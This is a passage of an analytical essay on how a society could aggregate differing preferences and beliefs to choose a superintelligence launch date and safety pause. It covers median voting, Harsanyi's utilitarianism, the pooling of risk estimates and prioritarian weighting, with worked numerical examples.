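Three groups are enough to show the problem. The first wants the capability in two years and a one-year pause. The second also wants a one-year pause, but wants the capability in eight years. The third wants the capability in five years and a four-year pause, because it thinks most of the safety gains will come from studying the finished system. For simplicity, suppose each group prefers whichever plan is nearer to its ideal on the map.

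A natural compromise is the median on each question: capability in five years and a one-year pause. But the group that wants the capability in eight years and the group that wants a four-year pause both prefer capability in six years and a two-year pause. That plan loses to capability in four years and a four-year pause, which is closer to the ideals of the group that wants the capability in two years and the group that wants the four-year pause. Both groups that want a one-year pause then vote to return to the original compromise (own example).

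The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that if people judge plans by distance from their own ideal and no plan is stable, such a chain of majority votes can lead from any plan to any other. Someone who controlled the order of votes could start with the compromise and, with majority support at each step, end with capability in 50 years and a 30-year pause, which all three groups would hate. McKelvey's result assumes that voters consider only the current choice, but real voters might see where the chain was going and refuse to take part.

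Instability in two dimensions also requires people to differ in more than one way. In the basic model, people care only about a plan's launch date and the launch risk on that date. If they agreed about the risk of every plan and differed only in their death rates, the comparison between the sicker and the healthier person would apply to plans just as it does to dates, and the median person's favourite plan would win. The three groups on the map also disagree about how much a pause would achieve, so no single ordering of the voters determines how they vote.

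Separate votes would be more stable. If the population voted on the capability date alone and then on the pause alone, the groups in the example would choose five years for the first and one year for the second. A majority would still prefer other combinations, but nobody could propose one. Legislatures often create stability this way, by dividing a question among committees or restricting amendments, and the outcome then depends partly on how they divide it.

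The world may end up with something like a single vote anyway. Bostrom thinks the capability date depends mostly on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition, so the pause may be the only period anyone can deliberately choose. If safety progress during the pause is fastest at the start, as he expects, and mortality does not fall, preferences over its length should be single-peaked, and the median voter's preferred length should win. By the time of that vote, some of today's voters would have died and new ones would have come of age, so the result might differ from what today's voters would have chosen.

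### What the median ignores

A voter affects the median only through which side of it their preferred date falls on. In the three-group example, with a launch in 9.4 years, the 60-year group loses 13 expected years compared with its best date, and the 10-year group loses 248. Launching one year earlier would give each member of the 10-year group another 34 expected years, while the 40-year group would lose 1.5 and the 60-year group 9.7 (own arithmetic). The earlier date would still lose the vote by two groups to one.

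If the group with 10 years left had only one year left, the median would not change. Its members would want a launch today instead of in four months, but both dates are earlier than the median of 9.4 years. Only about one in 12,000 of them would live to see the launch (own arithmetic). Similarly, a group that wanted to wait a thousand years would have no more effect than one that wanted to wait ten. This protects the median from exaggeration, but it also gives no extra weight to people with a great deal at stake.

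Changing the ballot would not fix this. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) proves that if people may have any single-peaked preferences, a rule that always chooses an efficient date and never rewards lying can depend only on their best dates. If the ballot also asked voters how many years they stood to gain or lose, a rule that used the answers would sometimes choose an inefficient date or reward lying. The 10-year group could report its 34 years, but the 60-year group would have a reason to report more than its 9.7.

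## Adding up gains and losses across people

A planner could use people's ages and health to estimate their expected years of life under each launch date, instead of asking voters how much they stand to gain or lose. The planner would then add up everyone's years for each date and pick the date with the largest total. Utilitarians, who think the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, would accept this method if a year of life were worth the same to everyone.

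For one person from each group in the three-group example, the totals are as follows (own arithmetic):

| Launch | 10 years left | 40 years left | 60 years left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 700 | 700 | 700 | 2,100 |
| In 5.0 years | 602 | 875 | 913 | 2,390 |
| In 5.9 years | 572 | 889 | 934 | 2,395 |
| In 9.4 years | 452 | 910 | 983 | 2,345 |
| In 12.7 years | 348 | 896 | 996 | 2,240 |

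The total peaks at 5.9 years, when the launch risk is 27%. The risk is lower, 19%, at the median's date of 9.4 years, but launching at 5.9 years instead gives each member of the 10-year group another 120 expected years and takes only 21 and 49 from each member of the other two groups. At 5.9 years the effects of further delay cancel out, because each year of waiting takes about 34 expected years from each person in the 10-year group and gives each person in the other two about 13 and 21.

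Any launch between four and eight years from now gives a total within 1% of the maximum, so small errors in the calculation would do little harm.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Why add, rather than combine people's prospects in some other way? The economist John Harsanyi began his 1955 article *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* by conceding that the old idea of social welfare as a sum of measurable utilities had not withstood its critics. He then recovered the sum from three assumptions about choices under risk:

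- Each person's preferences satisfy expected utility theory. This means that we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average. Economists call the numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.
- Society's ranking of gambles satisfies the same theory.
- If everyone thinks one gamble at least as good as another, so does society, and if someone also strictly prefers it, society does too. This is a Pareto condition.

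The gambles here are launch dates, since each date gives every person some chance of dying before the launch, dying in it, or surviving it. The theorem also applies only when the probabilities are objective or everyone agrees on them, as *utilitarianism with and without expected utility* points out. People disagree about the launch risk, although the three groups in the example agree on it.

These assumptions imply that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, add a condition that Harsanyi used without stating. For each person, there must be some pair of gambles between which only that person has a preference. The weights are then all positive, and unique once we fix a scale for each person's utility.

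Under the theorem, if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society must be too, so its ranking can depend only on people's utilities. Each person values a coin flip between a launch today and a launch in 12.7 years at exactly the average of their values for the two launches, and society must do the same. Only a weighted sum of utilities preserves these averages for every possible gamble. Multiplying the three groups' expected years, for example, does not, because it scores the coin flip higher than either date (own arithmetic).

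Some people would count that in favour of multiplying. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying expected utility theory to society, because a coin flip can be fairer than choosing one option for certain. A coin flip between two launch dates would give both the old and the young a chance at a date that suits them. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, the coin flip can never be better than the better of the two dates.

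Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the example, each date between 0.3 and 12.7 years maximises the weighted sum for some set of positive weights (own argument). So for a single decision about the launch, the theorem rules out almost nothing beyond what the Pareto test already does. It rules out more over many decisions, because society must use the same weights in all of them.

Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He thought an impartial person would choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes his conclusion that, with no further moral assumption, such a person would maximise the average of everyone's utilities. Someone who had a one-in-three chance of belonging to each group, and who cared only about expected lifespan, would choose a launch in 5.9 years and expect 798 years of life. But Harsanyi's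 argument assumes that different people would value being each member of society in the same way, which has attracted much criticism, according to *Fair Utilitarianism*.

### Harsanyi against Sen

Amartya Sen, another economist, accepted the mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. He took the same view of the equal-chance argument, which Harsanyi had also stated as a theorem. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) quote Sen as saying that one result was "about utilitarianism in a rather limited sense" and that the other, though more informative, was still "primarily a representation theorem".

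His objection was that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility may not measure well-being. Suppose a patient is indifferent between another 100 years of life for certain and a coin flip between immediate death and another 200 years. Her utility for 200 years must then be twice her utility for 100. But she might still think the second century would add less to her life than the first, and be indifferent only because she is willing to take risks. If so, her utilities predict her choices but don't measure how well her life would go, and adding up such utilities across people doesn't give their total well-being.

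Harsanyi did not understand what the second set of numbers was. In his reply, he complained that Sen would have society maximise a sum of utilities while refusing to call them welfare, and he called this a "camouflage operation". Sen imagined a conversation in which one speaker asks what the other's welfare numbers mean if they don't come from observed choices. The second answers that they come from introspection, and presumes that the first speaker's numbers do too, at least when the first speaker compares different people.

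Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, takes Harsanyi's side. She thinks the word "well-being" had no definite scale before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another, but there was no settled fact about whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. Harsanyi proposed a scale and then asked whether utilitarianism was true on it. She thinks nobody could coherently have asked more of him, so on her view the dispute is mostly about words.

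She accepts a second objection, however. Even if each person's utility measures that person's well-being, the theorem yields only a weighted sum and does not imply that the weights are equal.

Other economists remain divided. Mongin (1994) restated the theorem in a broader framework and argued that this answered at least one of Sen's major objections. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) agreed that John Broome and Mathias Risse, who had defended Harsanyi, had noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he did not think it was enough to make the defence succeed. Fleurbaey and Mongin suspect that prior sympathies influenced the debate. Economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's critique without examining it further, and those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it.

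Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's assumptions has to rank launch dates by a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whatever they call that sum, so the dispute can affect the date only through the choice of weights. The usual reason for weighting people equally is that equal gains in well-being matter equally, and to apply it we need to know when two people's gains are equal.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's

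Sceptics about such comparisons argue that we can observe our own feelings directly but other people's only through what they say and do. Lionel Robbins, the most influential sceptic, argued in the 1930s that no observation could show that two people had the same capacity for satisfaction. We can infer from people's choices that the patient prefers a launch today to one in ten years and that the twenty-year-old prefers the reverse, but neither ever chooses between her gain and his loss. Multiplying all of the patient's utilities by a thousand would leave her predicted choices unchanged but make her utilities dominate the sum.

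Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, starts his reply with an example. If you have a concert ticket you can't use, you'll probably ask yourself which friend would enjoy the concert most, and you won't think the question meaningless. In his view, people's enjoyment differs because of their genes, education and experience, so if we knew enough psychology, we could work out how much someone with a given history would enjoy a given situation. In practice we know little of the psychology and often make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures, but these mistakes don't make the comparisons meaningless.

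He also separates comparing people's gains and losses from comparing how well off they are to begin with. We need only the first comparison to add up utilities, and only the second to help the worst-off person first, as John Rawls recommended. So the planner who chose 5.9 years has to decide whether another expected year is worth as much to the twenty-year-old as to the patient, but not whether the twenty-year-old's present life is better.

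Harsanyi admits that some comparisons may be impossible. If a group of people claim to love an obscure kind of abstract art that you don't enjoy, you may be unable to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. He thinks this difficulty rarely arises with ordinary pleasures and misfortunes, which most political decisions are about. Dying at 75 is an ordinary misfortune, but a life of 1,400 years is much further from anyone's experience, and people may differ greatly in how much they would enjoy it.

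Still, a planner can check how much errors in the comparison would matter. If a year were worth half as much to the 10-year group as to the others, the sum would peak at 7.9 years instead of 5.9, and if it were worth twice as much, at 3.8. The median's date of 9.4 years would maximise the sum only if a year were worth about a quarter as much to the 10-year group as to everyone else (own arithmetic). A planner who was unsure of the exact ratio, but confident that it was nowhere near four to one, could therefore conclude that the median's date is too late.

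### Giving everyone the same scale

Another response to the sceptics is to build the scale from each person's preferences. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, set each person's utility to 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best, then add the utilities across people. They proved that this is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions for preferences over gambles.

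In the three-group example, never launching is everyone's worst option. Expected years range from 10 with no launch to 701 with the best date for the 10-year group, from 40 to 910 for the 40-year group, and from 60 to 996 for the 60-year group. A launch in 5.0 years scores 0.86 for the 10-year group, 0.96 for the 40-year group and 0.91 for the 60-year group. The 0.86 means that a member of the 10-year group would be indifferent between that launch and a gamble with an 86% chance of the group's best date and a 14% chance of no launch. By this report's own arithmetic, no other date has a higher total score.

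The date is almost a year earlier than before because the scale gives the oldest group's years more weight. The gap between the best and worst options is 691 years for that group and 936 years for the 60-year group. The scale counts each gap as one unit, so a year for someone in the oldest group counts as much as 1.35 years for someone in the 60-year group.

Karni and Weymark reach the same rule by adding a principle of impartiality to Harsanyi's assumptions. Under this principle, society should be indifferent between two options when two people have opposite, equally strong preferences and nobody else cares which is chosen. They measure the strength of a preference by the difference between the two options on the 0-to-1 scale. They acknowledge that this treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being "even if they do not", and they defend it as a moral judgment. Robbins, whom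 they quote, also thought that the assumption of equal capacity could be justified only by an ethical principle.

Adding up raw life-years also involves a moral judgment, that every year is equally valuable whoever lives it. People with more years at stake therefore have more influence on the result. Under the 0-to-1 scale, everyone's whole range counts the same, however small it is. Someone with 60 years left who will be excluded from the longer life even if the launch succeeds would lose at most 30 expected years from a launch today. The scale counts those 30 years as heavily as the 936 years at stake for someone the same age who will be included. This seems wrong as a measure of how much people gain and lose, though defenders of the scale might reply that everyone deserves an equal say.

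The scale also depends on which options are available. Suppose a treaty rules out never launching and any launch more than 12.7 years from now. Nobody in the example wanted to wait longer than that. But the worst option for the 10-year group is now a launch in 12.7 years, which still gives it 348 expected years, and the worst for the others is a launch today. The three ranges become 353, 210 and 296 years, and the best date moves from 5.0 to 6.9 years from now (own arithmetic). Someone who wanted a later launch could get it by removing options that nobody would have chosen.

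This violates Arrow's independence condition. Dhillon and Mertens quote an argument that some violation is unavoidable. If preferences are the only evidence, we can learn that someone strongly prefers one date to another only by seeing how that person compares both dates with other options. Adding up raw life-years avoids the problem because the unit does not come from people's preferences.

### If extra years are worth less

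So far, the thousandth extra year of life has counted as much as the first. In some calculations, Bostrom assumes that a life of x years is worth x^0.74 to the person who lives it, so doubling its length makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable.

Applying the curve to the number of years each person actually lives barely moves the peak of the total, from 5.9 years to 6.0 (own arithmetic). All survivors can expect the same 1,400 years, so the curve reduces the value of surviving the launch by nearly the same proportion for everyone, and the balance between the groups hardly changes.

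Bostrom's own formula gives a much longer delay, about eight years, because it averages over the chance of dying of ordinary causes before applying the curve. A member of the 10-year group who waits eight years for a successful launch has a 45% chance of living to see it, and would then expect another 1,400 years. The formula treats that gamble as a sure 635 years. Someone who values each extra year less than the last would much prefer the sure 635 years, so the formula understates the harm of the delay (own argument). Harsanyi's theorem requires utilities of final outcomes, which favours the first calculation.

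A much steeper decline would change the result. If people valued everything after a successful launch no more than another 100 years of ordinary life, the sum would peak at 9.6 years. The years before the launch would then be a larger share of what people had to lose.

A declining value of extra years also differs from a moral rule that gives more weight to the worse off. Bostrom compares two reasons for giving a hundred-dollar bill to a poor person instead of a rich one. The poor person may benefit more from it, and may have a stronger claim even if both would benefit equally. Only the first reason affects the size of the gains that a utilitarian adds up.

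### Why one average person gives the wrong date

In the example, Bostrom's average person, who has 40 years left, would want a launch in 9.4 years, three and a half years later than the date that maximises the sum. Part of the gap arises because the three groups average 36.7 years left rather than 40, but a person with 36.7 years left would still want to wait 8.7 years.

The rest comes from averaging people's life expectancies before choosing the best date. A person with 10 years left has an annual mortality hazard of 10%, six times that of a person with 60 years left. Their average life expectancy is 35 years, which corresponds to a hazard of 2.9%, but the average of their two hazards is 5.8%. Averaging life expectancies therefore understates the population's mortality and the harm from delay.

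Averaging the hazards errs in the opposite direction and gives a launch date that is too early. The three groups' average hazard is 4.7%, and a person with that hazard would want to launch in 4.7 years. The frailest die first, so the death rate among survivors falls over time, but the calculation keeps it at today's average.

The correct average follows from the slope formula given earlier for a single person. For a population, we add up everyone's slopes and look for the date at which the total is zero. The condition turns out to be the same as for one person, except that m, the mortality hazard, becomes

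M(t) = Σ mᵢe^(−mᵢt) / Σ e^(−mᵢt)

This is the average hazard among the people who would still be alive at time t (own derivation). At 5.9 years it is 4.0% a year, which corresponds to a remaining life expectancy of 25 years. So one person can represent the population, but identifying that person requires working out the date first.

The error can also be in the opposite direction. If the launch risk were 95% and fell by 3% a year, the person with 36.7 years left would want to wait about 24 years, but the sum would be highest with a wait of about 25 years. By then, few people in the 10-year group would still be alive, and the survivors would be healthier than the original average.

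The size of the error depends on how many people are close to death, and one third is a high share. If only a tenth of the population had 10 years left and the other two groups split the rest equally, the sum would peak at 9.5 years and the average person's best date would be 10.5 (own arithmetic). The real gap could be similarly modest, but to calculate it we would need the number of people at each age and in each state of health, as well as the average.

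## Disagreement about how dangerous the launch is

The planner who added up life-years gave all three groups the same launch risk, 50%. Harsanyi's theorem requires people to agree on such probabilities, but real people don't. Bostrom writes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, think superintelligence would almost certainly cause human extinction. He mentions other critics who would refuse even a 10% chance of extinction. His tables cover risks from 1% to 99%, although he says the extremes may be unrealistic.

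Disagreement about the risk moves the best launch date about as much as differences in age do. At the example's 10% annual rate of safety progress, someone with 40 years left should want a launch today if the risk is below 19%. They should wait 9.4 years if it is 50% and 15.9 years if it is 99% (own arithmetic). The best dates for people with 10 and 60 years left are 12.4 years apart when both groups put the risk at 50%.

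Some of the spread in estimates comes from people answering different questions. The launch risk is the chance of extinction if superintelligence is launched. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction from AI this century, but only an even chance that anyone launches superintelligence by then, puts the launch risk at 20%. The launch risk also differs from the chance of misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend). Bostrom thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. A person who is 90% sure of misalignment, but thinks only half of misaligned systems would kill everyone, puts the launch risk at 45%.

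People also disagree about how quickly waiting reduces the risk. If the risk is 99% today and falls by only 1% a year, the person with 40 years left should wait 35.5 years rather than 15.9 (own arithmetic).

### Why beliefs are different from interests

The patient and the twenty-year-old from the start of this report want different dates because their situations differ, and neither is making a mistake. But if one person puts the launch risk at 95% and another at 26%, at least one of them is wrong.

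*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) shows why it matters whether people trade because their tastes differ or because their beliefs differ. If Alice likes apples, Bob likes bananas, and they swap fruit, nobody has any reason to talk them out of it. Now suppose Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is one third, and they bet a dollar each. The two trades are mathematically identical, and both people in each pair expect to gain. But Ann and Bill expect to gain only because they disagree about a fact, and one of them will lose a dollar when the year ends.

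Gilboa and colleagues accept that it is coherent to treat a probability as just part of a mathematical description of somebody's choices, which can't be mistaken, but they don't find this view useful. People ask experts for probabilities, and criticise each other for wishful thinking, in a way that they don't with tastes. Gilboa and colleagues also reject the opposite view, that science can measure every probability so well that reasonable people would always agree. The launch risk seems to fall in between, because evidence bears on it but nobody can repeat the launch many times to measure how often people survive.

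### Agreeing for opposite reasons

People with different interests can still prefer nearly the same launch date if they also disagree about the risk. For example, suppose an older person with 10 years left puts today's launch risk at 95%, a younger person with 60 years left puts it at 26%, and both expect the risk to fall by 10% a year. The best date is then 6.4 years away for the older person and 6.5 years away for the younger one (own arithmetic). At least one of the polls described earlier makes this pairing of age and belief plausible.

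These two people would vote for similar dates, so they would hardly notice that they disagreed about the danger. The older person wants to wait, despite having little time left, because they think a launch now would almost certainly kill them. The younger person thinks a launch now would probably go well, but wants to wait because they have plenty of time to make it even safer. If they swapped beliefs, the older person would want to launch today and the younger would want to wait 18.8 years.

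The two people would also stop agreeing on a launch date if, rather than swapping estimates of the danger, they talked and both accepted the average, 60.5%. The older person's best date would then be 2.1 years away and the younger's 14.5 years away.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), he imagines a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge across the river to its rich neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they hope it will end their backward way of life, and the rest want it because they are sure it won't. Mongin thinks their agreement gives an outside funder no reason either to build the bridge or to refuse, because the funder's reasons have to come from the citizens' reasons, and these conflict.

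This challenges the Pareto condition, which has looked like the safest assumption in the subject. The challenge is hard to dismiss as a special case, because Mongin shows that under the standard theory of subjective probability, any two people who hold different beliefs and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders will agree spuriously about infinitely many choices.

Still, if both people want a launch in about six and a half years, a planner who picks another date chooses one that everyone affected considers worse, and seems to need a better justification than disapproving of their reasons. A planner who thinks one of them is badly wrong about the danger has a better justification, but it depends on the planner's own estimate of the risk, which the Pareto condition doesn't provide.

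### Why tastes and beliefs don't add up together

The planner could extend Harsanyi's approach to beliefs by combining everyone's probabilities into one probability for society and everyone's utilities into one utility function, then picking the option with the highest expected utility. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved that if such a procedure always gives Pareto-optimal results and respects any belief that everyone shares, society's beliefs must always be those of one fixed person, a dictator.

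Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, got a similar result without assuming that the planner handles beliefs and values separately. If the planner must follow every unanimous strict preference, then apart from some special cases, either society's probabilities or its utilities are those of one person. Under the strong Pareto condition, which also covers cases where some people are indifferent, no solution exists outside those special cases. In one of them, where everyone agrees on all probabilities, Harsanyi's weighted sum still works.

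A dictator would satisfy the weaker condition because a planner who copies one person's preferences can never contradict a unanimous preference, which that person shares. Any planner who gives weight to more than one person can contradict one. Suppose the planner adds up the older and younger person's expected years, but gives the older one's risk estimate three quarters of the weight, so that today's launch risk is about 78%. The total is highest for a launch in 9.6 years (own arithmetic), although both people would prefer 6.5. With equal weights the planner also chooses 6.5 years, but only because of the particular numbers in this example.

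The median vote avoids the theorem. It doesn't require working out what society believes or values, so it can accept a date that everyone prefers (own argument). But it treats spurious agreement the same as real agreement.

### Requiring shared beliefs

The mildest fix is to keep the Pareto condition but apply it less often. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) applies it only to choices between options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The paper motivates this restriction with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each gains 1 if he wins and loses 5 if he dies, so each needs to be more than 83% sure of winning, and both are that sure. Society shouldn't cite their agreement as a reason for the duel.

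Gilboa and colleagues proved that a planner who follows even this weak condition, and who obeys expected utility theory, must use a weighted sum of people's utilities and a weighted average of their probabilities. The older and younger person disagree about the risk of every launch date, so the condition never applies directly to a choice between two launches. The planner must still use some average of their two probabilities, 95% and 26%.

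The planner still has to decide how much weight to give each person's estimate of the danger when averaging them. Giving the younger person's estimate three quarters of the weight would bring the launch forward to 2.4 years from now, while giving the older person's estimate that weight would put it at 9.6 years (own arithmetic). Harsanyi's theorem also leaves open how much weight to give each person's interests, so the planner has two sets of weights to choose.

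The condition also depends only on whether people agree about a probability, not on why they agree. Suppose one person thinks today's launch risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, while another thinks it is 20% and will stay there. They agree that a launch in 8.7 years would have a 20% chance of killing everyone (own example), so that launch counts as uncontroversial under the condition. Dietrich (2021) objects to this sort of agreement in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, calling it indirectly spurious.

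The 2014 proposal from Gilboa and colleagues allows people to hold different beliefs, as long as some single belief could justify what they all want. In their example, a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. An investor thinks the chance is 30% but still finds the deal worth taking. The deal passes because both would still want it if they both believed 90%. The oil bet fails because there is no probability at which Ann and Bill would both expect to profit.

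In the simple launch model, this no-betting condition never blocks a change of date that everyone prefers. The more dangerous a launch looks today, the more attractive a later date becomes, whatever a person's age. So if everyone prefers the later of two dates, they would all still prefer it after adopting the most pessimistic estimate among them, and if everyone prefers the earlier date, the same is true of the most optimistic estimate (own argument). A launch in about 6.5 years therefore beats every date that both people like less. But the shared estimate that justifies rejecting an earlier date is 95%, and the one that justifies rejecting a later date is 26%. No single estimate makes 6.5 years the best date for both people.

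I don't think this shows that the agreement is sound. The condition is meant to catch people who are betting against each other, and the older and younger person aren't, since if both are alive at the launch, they will either both survive it or both die in it. Mongin's complaint is about what their agreement proves, which the condition doesn't test.

*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter test, which requires everyone to prefer the change under each person's belief in turn. At 26% the older person would rather launch today than in 6.5 years, so the shared date no longer beats an immediate launch. It also doesn't beat a launch in 15 years, which the younger person would prefer at 95%. The test avoids endorsing spurious agreement, but it rejects only dates more than 18.8 years away and leaves everything from today until then undecided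 (own arithmetic).

All these tests also assume that people have a definite probability in mind. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting condition may be too narrow for people who don't. Most of the public may well have no definite probability in mind for how dangerous the launch is.

### Two ways to average

A planner who pools opinions has to choose a kind of average. Linear pooling, the familiar kind, adds the probabilities and divides by the number of people. Geometric pooling multiplies the probabilities that people give to each possibility, takes the nth root for n people, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For the older and younger person, the square root of 0.95 × 0.26 is 0.497 for disaster, and the square root of 0.05 × 0.74 is 0.192 for survival. Rescaling these results gives a launch risk of 72%.

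The table below gives the resulting launch dates. In the geometric row, people are estimating the first safe launch date, so the yearly fall in risk stays at 10% (own arithmetic).

| Estimate of today's risk used for both people | Best date with 10 years left | Best date with 60 years left | Highest total of expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger person's, 26% | Today | 6.5 years | Today |
| Linear average, 60.5% | 2.1 years | 14.5 years | 6.5 years |
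| Geometric average, 72% | 3.8 years | 16.2 years | 8.7 years |
| Older person's, 95% | 6.4 years | 18.8 years | 12.1 years |

The argument for geometric pooling is that it gives the same launch date whether a planner combines people's estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose researchers run a safety test that a harmless system always passes and a deadly one passes a quarter of the time, and today's system passes. The older person's estimate of the probability that the system is deadly should fall from 95% to 83%, and the younger's from 26% to 8%. A planner who takes the linear average of the new estimates gets 45% and launches in 3.0 years, while one who averaged before the test and then updated the average gets 28% and launches today. With geometric pooling, both planners get 39% and launch in 1.3 years (own arithmetic).

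Dietrich finds the same problem in a version of the duel where both gentlemen learn something about their weapons. He proves that, under mild conditions, the only rules that let a group maximise expected utility and update correctly on news everyone receives are those that add up members' utilities and pool their beliefs geometrically. A group that uses any other kind of rule can't stick to its own plans, and whoever controls the release of test results could steer the launch date by choosing when to publish them.

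Geometric pooling also has drawbacks. The 8.7 years in the table is later than either person wants, so the planner would be overriding a unanimous preference. Dietrich's theorem allows this because it applies the Pareto condition only when people agree about every probability. Geometric pooling also gives extreme opinions more weight. If the older person moved from 95% to 99.9%, the linear average would rise by about two points, to 63%, while the geometric one would rise from 72% to 95%. If one person were completely certain of disaster, the geometric average would be 100% unless someone else were completely certain of the opposite.

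### Whose estimates should count

Averaging opinions can lose information, because an opinion is often a clue to evidence that its holder has seen. Mongin describes two people who each draw a ball from an urn with a few white balls and many black ones, then put it back without seeing the other's. A planner asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew white will say odd, since the other person probably drew black. If both say odd, the planner can work out that both drew white and that the total is even, the opposite of what both people reasonably believed.

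Suppose two AI safety evaluators both begin with a launch risk of 10%, and each privately sees evidence that raises it to 30%. Any average of their estimates is 30%, but if their evidence is independent, the two pieces together should raise the risk to 62%. For a person with 40 years left, raising the risk from 30% to 62% moves the best launch date from 4.5 years away to 11.5 (own arithmetic). Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, find that people miss that two weak signs of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. If both evaluators had read the same test report, 30% would be right. The planner can't tell from the two estimates alone whether the evidence is independent or shared.

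In principle, discussion should resolve this disagreement. Mongin cites Robert Aumann's theorem that two people can't go on disagreeing if they begin with the same probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge between them. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bostrom have all published their views and still disagree, so presumably they started from different assumptions or don't trust each other's judgement. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) notes that the standard theory lets rational people reasonably hold different beliefs.

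Developers have seen the most evidence about their own systems. They also have the most to gain from an early launch, in money and in reputation, and both facts could make them more optimistic than the public. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a developer's confidence comes from test results and how much from wishful thinking. The public has less of a stake in any company's success but mostly hasn't seen the tests, and many people's opinions may come from the same few news stories. A million such opinions are much weaker evidence than a million independent ones. I would give the most weight to estimates from people who have seen the evidence and won't profit from the answer, such as outside evaluators with full access, though there are few of them and somebody has to choose them.

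Asking for estimates also gives people a reason to misreport them. Suppose everyone in the three-group example really believes that the launch risk is 50%, and a planner averages the groups' reports before adding up expected years. If the 60-year group claims to believe 99%, the launch moves from 5.9 years away to 9.3, much closer to the date that group wants (own arithmetic). Paying people later for accuracy can discourage this with most forecasts, but nobody would be alive to be paid for correctly predicting human extinction. Forecasters' records on nearer and smaller questions are some evidence of their judgement, but not of how well it carries over to this question.

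It might be better to ask voters how much launch risk they would accept than to ask them for a date. A person's risk threshold, the launch risk at which they stop wanting to wait, depends on life expectancy and the pace of safety progress, but not on how dangerous a launch would be today. The older person's threshold is 48% and the younger's is 13%, so a ballot on acceptable risk would reveal their conflict even though they prefer the same date. In the three-group example, the median threshold is 19%. Voters could settle on that figure and let experts judge when the risk has fallen to it (own argument).

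The division doesn't fully separate the two roles, because voters would still need a view about the pace of progress. It also gives the experts a lot of power. With the threshold fixed at 19%, the launch would come in 3.2 years if the experts put today's risk at 26%, and in 15.5 years if they put it at 95% (own arithmetic).

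## Giving priority to the worse off

The plain sum, which put the launch 5.9 years away, counted an expected year the same whether it went to someone with ten years left or sixty. Prioritarians object because they think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom argues that their view favours an earlier launch. Whether it does depends on who counts as worse off, and on whether the planner looks at people's chances or how their lives turn out.

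### The prioritarian sum

A utilitarian adds up everyone's well-being. A prioritarian first applies a function g to each person's well-being, u, and then adds up the results:

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

The function g always rises, so more well-being is always better. But it gets flatter as well-being increases, so the same gain adds less to the total if the recipient already has a lot. If g is the logarithm, a small gain counts twice as much for someone with half as much well-being.

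This moral weighting is separate from the declining value of extra years to the person who lives them, and the two can move the launch in opposite directions. In Bostrom's tables, with a launch risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait for the average person is 6.7 years if every year is worth the same and 8.4 years if extra years are worth less. Both figures assume that life after the launch is twice as good, and discount the future by 3% a year. When extra years are worth less, people have less to gain from the launch relative to what they already have, so they want to wait longer for the risk to fall. Applying g to people's expected years changes only how much weight each person gets in the compromise, not anyone's best date.

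In the three-group example, the sum of the logarithms of expected remaining years is highest for a launch in 4.7 years, when the risk is 30% (own arithmetic). Compared with the date that maximizes the plain sum, this date gives each member of the 10-year group 40 more expected years, while members of the other two groups lose 19 and 29 years.

Stronger priority for the worse off brings the launch further forward, but only gradually. If a gain counted four times as much for someone with half the expected years, the launch would come in 3.9 years. For a launch in two years, the gain would have to count about 700 times as much. A planner who cared only about the worst-off group would launch in 0.3 years, the best date for that group (own arithmetic). The effect is mild because an early launch gives the groups fairly similar life expectancies. With a launch in 4.7 years, the 10-year group can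 expect 612 more years and the 60-year group 905.

### Bostrom's case for an earlier launch

Bostrom's tables support his claim that the worse off have less to lose and more to gain from the gamble. Someone with 40 years left should wait 6.7 years if they expect life after the launch to be twice as good, but only 4.1 years if they expect it to be ten times as good. His other reason, that the old and the sick cannot wait for better odds, matters only if they are the people who deserve extra weight.

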